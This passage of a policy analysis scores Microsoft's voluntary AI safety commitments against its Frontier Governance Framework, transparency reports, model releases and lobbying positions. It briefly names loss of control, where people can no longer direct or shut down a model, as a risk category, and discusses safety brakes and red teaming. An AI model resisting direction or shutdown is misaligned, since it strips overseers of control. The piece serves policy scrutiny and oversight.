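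| Autonomy | Does several days' worth of general work and corrects complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the labour cost |

Microsoft first runs a model through benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. If the model performs significantly beyond the existing frontier, Microsoft tests it directly for the three dangerous capabilities. Testers have to try to bring out the model's full ability, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools, because a model that fails a simple test may pass after such changes. They also consider how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools.

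When a model rates high or critical, Microsoft tightens security around its weights, adds safeguards such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, and tests it again. The rating has to come down to low or medium before release. If Microsoft can't sufficiently reduce a risk, it says it "will pause development and deployment" until it can. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision.

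This supplies much of what was missing in 2023. Microsoft has published thresholds, attached consequences to them, and committed to pausing. But the thresholds are imprecise. The British guidance called for thresholds on which independent observers would agree, and two competent testers could easily disagree about whether a model's help was "meaningful". Microsoft defended qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is immature. That is reasonable, but it means the company that wants to release the model gets to interpret the thresholds. Microsoft also said it would use outside evaluators "as appropriate", and admitted that security for critical-risk models needed more work.

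The February 2026 revision of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* added two capabilities: loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour at scale. Neither has thresholds yet. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept, so the Framework's treatment of these two is roughly as developed as the 2023 answer was.

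The revision also changed which models the rules cover. The 2025 version applied to any model that Microsoft expected might have frontier capabilities, and to any whose initial training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The new version covers models that fall under frontier AI laws such as those of the European Union, California and New York, plus models that Microsoft substantially fine-tunes. Outsiders can check a legal definition more easily than a company's expectations, but Microsoft no longer promises to cover a dangerous model that falls outside those laws. It also dropped the requirement to repeat the deeper tests every six months, and now repeats them when a model's risk changes materially, but it promised to publish any material revision of the Framework within 30 days.

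Neither version mentions the Deployment Safety Board or gives the thresholds that Microsoft agreed with OpenAI. The 2026 text describes the Framework as governing "first party" development, meaning models that Microsoft builds itself. Microsoft has therefore filled the gap for its own models but not for OpenAI's, which were the main subject of the answer that British officials read in 2023.

The Framework matters more now that Microsoft trains its own frontier models. *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI* (Microsoft AI, 2026) described that work in October, and *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026) followed in November. Microsoft has promised to publish the risk classification of every model it assesses under the Framework.

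## Scoring Microsoft against its promises

The White House commitments outlasted the administration that obtained them. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the companies' promises "were not undone", Wang and colleagues wrote later that year. The companies had said they would follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect. The United States still relies on self-regulation for frontier AI, so by their own terms the promises still apply. However, the White House officials who had said they would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities have left.

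The Trump administration obtained a pledge of its own in September 2026, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Microsoft did not, so the new accord can't replace what the company signed in 2023.

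### The 2025 score

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies: the seven original signatories, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in 2024. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not press reports or leaks. They scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators, which made 480 scores in total. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed on 75.6% of first scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

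Microsoft earned 22 of the 30 points, or 73.3%. That put it fourth, behind OpenAI (25), Anthropic (24) and Google (23), and above the average of 53.3%. It got full marks for rewarding people who find flaws and for labelling AI-generated content. It did worst on red teaming, with one point out of three.

| Indicator Microsoft missed | Reason | Companies that earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside red teaming | Unclear whether outside experts had tested its models | 8 |
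| Red teaming of all the listed risks | Its testing tool did not cover autonomy or self-replication | 2 |
| Sharing information with government | No disclosed channel for its own models | 2 |
| Programme to detect insider threats | None described for its AI models or services | 2 |
| Reporting safety evaluations | Published results, but none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 5 |
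| Reporting on risks to society | No evidence found | 7 |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | Had a Responsible AI Council, but showed no evidence of empowering such a team | 2 |
| Helping citizens understand AI | One series with the comedian Trevor Noah, not a sustained effort | 0 |

Microsoft's most embarrassing miss was on outside red teaming, because half of the companies earned that point. The company had written about building capacity for outside testing, but it hadn't made clear whether any outsider had attacked its models.

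Microsoft didn't earn the point for sharing information with government. It sells services to federal agencies, but the researchers didn't count this because Microsoft hadn't disclosed what it tells those agencies and hadn't described a separate arrangement for its own models, as opposed to the OpenAI models it sells through Azure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, because both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

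MIT Technology Review did an earlier check in 2024, relying on the original signatories' own answers. It found more progress on red teaming and watermarks than on sharing information or public reporting.

### How much the score depends on the method

A company got no point if the researchers found no document, even though only the sixth commitment, on public reports, required it to publish anything. Microsoft may well have a programme to detect insider threats and prefer not to describe it. The score therefore measures what Microsoft had shown by the end of 2024, which is less than what it had done. The two misses on public reporting are different, because that commitment was a promise to publish.

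The method also helped Microsoft, which earned three of its 22 points by belonging to organisations. The researchers credited Microsoft with sharing information with other companies because it was a member of the Frontier Model Forum, although outsiders can't see what it has shared there.

The study scored each company on its flagship model, which for Microsoft was Phi-4, a small language model. The July 2023 wording limits five of the commitments to models more powerful than the frontier of the time, which included GPT-4, and Phi-4 arguably falls short of that. Five of Microsoft's eight misses come under those commitments, so on a strict reading Microsoft may not have broken its word in any of those five cases.

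Dropping the five limited commitments entirely doesn't raise Microsoft's score, though. It earned eight of the 11 remaining indicators, which is again 73%. Its rank is less stable. On those 11 indicators, Microsoft ties with Meta for third place, and Anthropic falls behind both. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, Microsoft averages 74% and passes Google, at 72%. I would trust the score of about three quarters but put little weight on the fourth-place rank, especially since the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company and only one point separates Microsoft from Google.

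A bigger problem is that Phi-4 was not the model behind Microsoft's best-known AI products. Those relied heavily on OpenAI's models, and the study scored OpenAI for testing them. The 73% is therefore weak evidence of how carefully Microsoft reviewed the models most of its customers were using.

### The additional pledges

The promise to publish an annual transparency report is the easiest of Microsoft's own pledges to score. The company published the first report in 2024 and the second in 2025, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) is the third. According to the 2026 report, Microsoft carried out pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. It also reviewed more than 450 "Sensitive Uses", meaning uses that could seriously affect someone's safety, rights or life opportunities. Its internal AI Red Team ran more than 100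 operations in 2025.

These figures show that the review process is busy, but judging how strict it is would require knowing how many products the reviewers blocked, delayed or sent back for changes. The report's summary of the year's progress gives only the number of reviews.

The best evidence on image labels is Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which it submitted under a voluntary international reporting scheme. In the report, Microsoft said that every image from Bing Image Creator carried Content Credentials, the signed record of origin it had promised.

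| Pledge | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report every year | Reports in 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Kept |
| Implement the NIST framework and attest to it in contracts | Microsoft organises its risk work around the framework's four functions; customers would have to confirm the contract clause | Partly kept |
| Explore joining the national research resource pilot | The National Science Foundation named Microsoft as a partner when it launched the pilot in January 2024 | Kept |
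| Attach data about origin to AI images | All Bing Image Creator images carry it | Kept for Bing Image Creator |
| Support licensing | Smith backed it in 2023 and asked for other binding rules in 2026 | Partly kept |
| Know-your-customer checks | Depends on the identity checks Microsoft makes before sensitive uses of powerful models | Open |
| Support a national registry | Depends on Microsoft's position on actual proposals to create one | Open |

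Microsoft could easily improve the NIST verdict by publishing its standard contract clause. Its work on labels goes somewhat further than it promised. Microsoft now pairs data about a file's origin with watermarks in the content itself. People can strip the origin data from a file, sometimes just by taking a screenshot.

### What happened to licensing

Smith was still arguing for licensing in the autumn of 2023, but his later public statements have a different emphasis. His May 2025 post "Winning the AI race" was about strengthening American computing and innovation. In July 2026 he described Washington's AI policy as "Regulation without transparent or complete rules", according to Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*. The remark followed abrupt export-control moves against Anthropic and OpenAI, as Stan (2026) reported. His complaint is consistent with Microsoft's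 2023 call for a regulator and a defined threshold.

Smith made a fuller case in October 2026. He told the BBC that a washing machine faces more safety rules than AI does. According to Sunil (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules*, Smith wanted global rules that would:

- require companies to file incident reports;
- require them to notify victims when rogue AI agents breach their systems;
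- provide an "emergency brake" to halt potentially harmful activity.

Mills (2026), in *AI Needs Safety Laws Like Washing Machines, Brad Smith*, also demands independent, government-led evaluation of AI products before they reach the market.

That last demand comes closest to licensing, and it would have much of the same effect if a failed evaluation blocked the release. But the 2023 proposal would have applied before a large training run began, and it also covered the operators of AI data centres. Neither idea appears in Sunil's account of the October interview, nor does the word "licence".

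So Microsoft's position has shifted from licensing developers towards the kind of safety rules that governments apply to other products. Smith still wants legal duties, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, appeared to push back against Trump's call for the companies to regulate themselves. These statements also don't withdraw Microsoft's support for licensing.

According to Sunil, Smith didn't endorse any bill in Congress. Microsoft's lobbying on the 2026 bills would be better evidence than an interview. If its lobbyists have worked to remove licensing or approval requirements, the verdict should drop from "partly kept" to "broken".

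### The models Microsoft now trains itself

The strictest promises of July 2023 applied only to highly capable models that Microsoft might train in future, so they required little of it at the time. They matter now because Microsoft's in-house AI division sells the MAI family of models, which includes MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft AI released seven more. It said that MAI Code 2 reached 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beat GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task.

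Microsoft can hardly argue that none of its models is highly capable after advertising them this way. The same claims are relevant to the thresholds in its Frontier Governance Framework. A model that could do the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level would be high-risk for autonomy, and a model that finds security flaws for defenders may be able to find them for attackers too. A benchmark score doesn't prove that either model crosses a threshold, but it is a good reason to want the results of the dangerous-capability tests.

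Microsoft wrote in its 2025 report to the G7 scheme that evaluations of highly capable models covered by the Framework involve qualified outside experts before release "as appropriate". That is weaker than its July promise to have one or more outside experts test every such model. In its answer on outside expertise, Microsoft also didn't name a model that outsiders had tested.

Microsoft seems to have done better on the internal half of its testing promise. It had said that people independent of the product teams would red team its high-risk systems, and according to the same report, the AI Red Team, a central group outside the product teams, does this. Developers generally red team their own products if Microsoft doesn't class them as high-risk, so whether a product gets independent red teaming depends largely on who decides its risk level.

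Developers publish model cards that summarize a model's abilities, limits and tests. Unlike a general policy, a card can show what happened to a particular model. Microsoft published one for MAI-Image-1, along with a summary of its training data, when it released that model under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For MAI Cyber 2 Flash, a card would support the 2023 pledge if it described tests by outsiders before 17 November and reported what they found about cyberattacks. A card that described only Microsoft's own tests would count against it. The risk classification Microsoft has promised to publish for each model it assesses offers a second check.

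The safety plan that Microsoft promised to write before training is harder to judge, because Microsoft may keep it private. The company could resolve this by publishing a dated, redacted version.

### Testing with governments

Microsoft lost a point for sharing information with government, but that score may be out of date. On 5 May 2026, Microsoft announced work on AI evaluation with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and Britain's AI Security Institute. IT Brief UK reports that it has also worked with the institutes in Australia and Singapore. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report describes one of the US projects, research on how to detect techniques that compromise AI agents' workflows.

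Wang and colleagues gave the point only for information a company shares with government but does not make public. Joint research of this kind could easily qualify, and it is closer to the commitment than selling software to federal agencies.

Government testing of a finished model before release, which Microsoft agreed at Bletchley to work on, would be much stronger evidence. Sunil writes that the British institute gets early access to models under voluntary agreements with major developers, but doesn't list the developers. It would help to know whether the institutes receive Microsoft's MAI models, how long they have to test them, and whether Microsoft waits for their findings before release.

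Microsoft has also set up an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents. The alliance's stated purpose is to expand research into priority risks, which is worthwhile but different from testing a product. The alliance would help Microsoft meet its pledge on outside red-teaming if the universities attacked a model early enough for Microsoft to change it or hold it back.

### The draft code of conduct

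On 14 September 2026, Microsoft opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for its MAI models, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The 37-page draft aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

In 2023, Smith spoke of keeping AI under human control, but Microsoft's concrete promise covered only safety brakes for the critical-infrastructure systems it builds itself. The draft code extends the idea to the behaviour of MAI models in general.

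However, even an excellent final version of the code can't replace the brakes that Microsoft promised. The code describes how a model ought to behave, but training may not fully succeed in producing that behavior, and a brake has to work even when training has failed. Nadella made a similar point in October, when he argued that companies should assume a model is compromised and keep the controls separate from it.

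The code also isn't in force yet. Microsoft intends it to guide model development from 2027, so the models it released in November 2026 are too early to test it.
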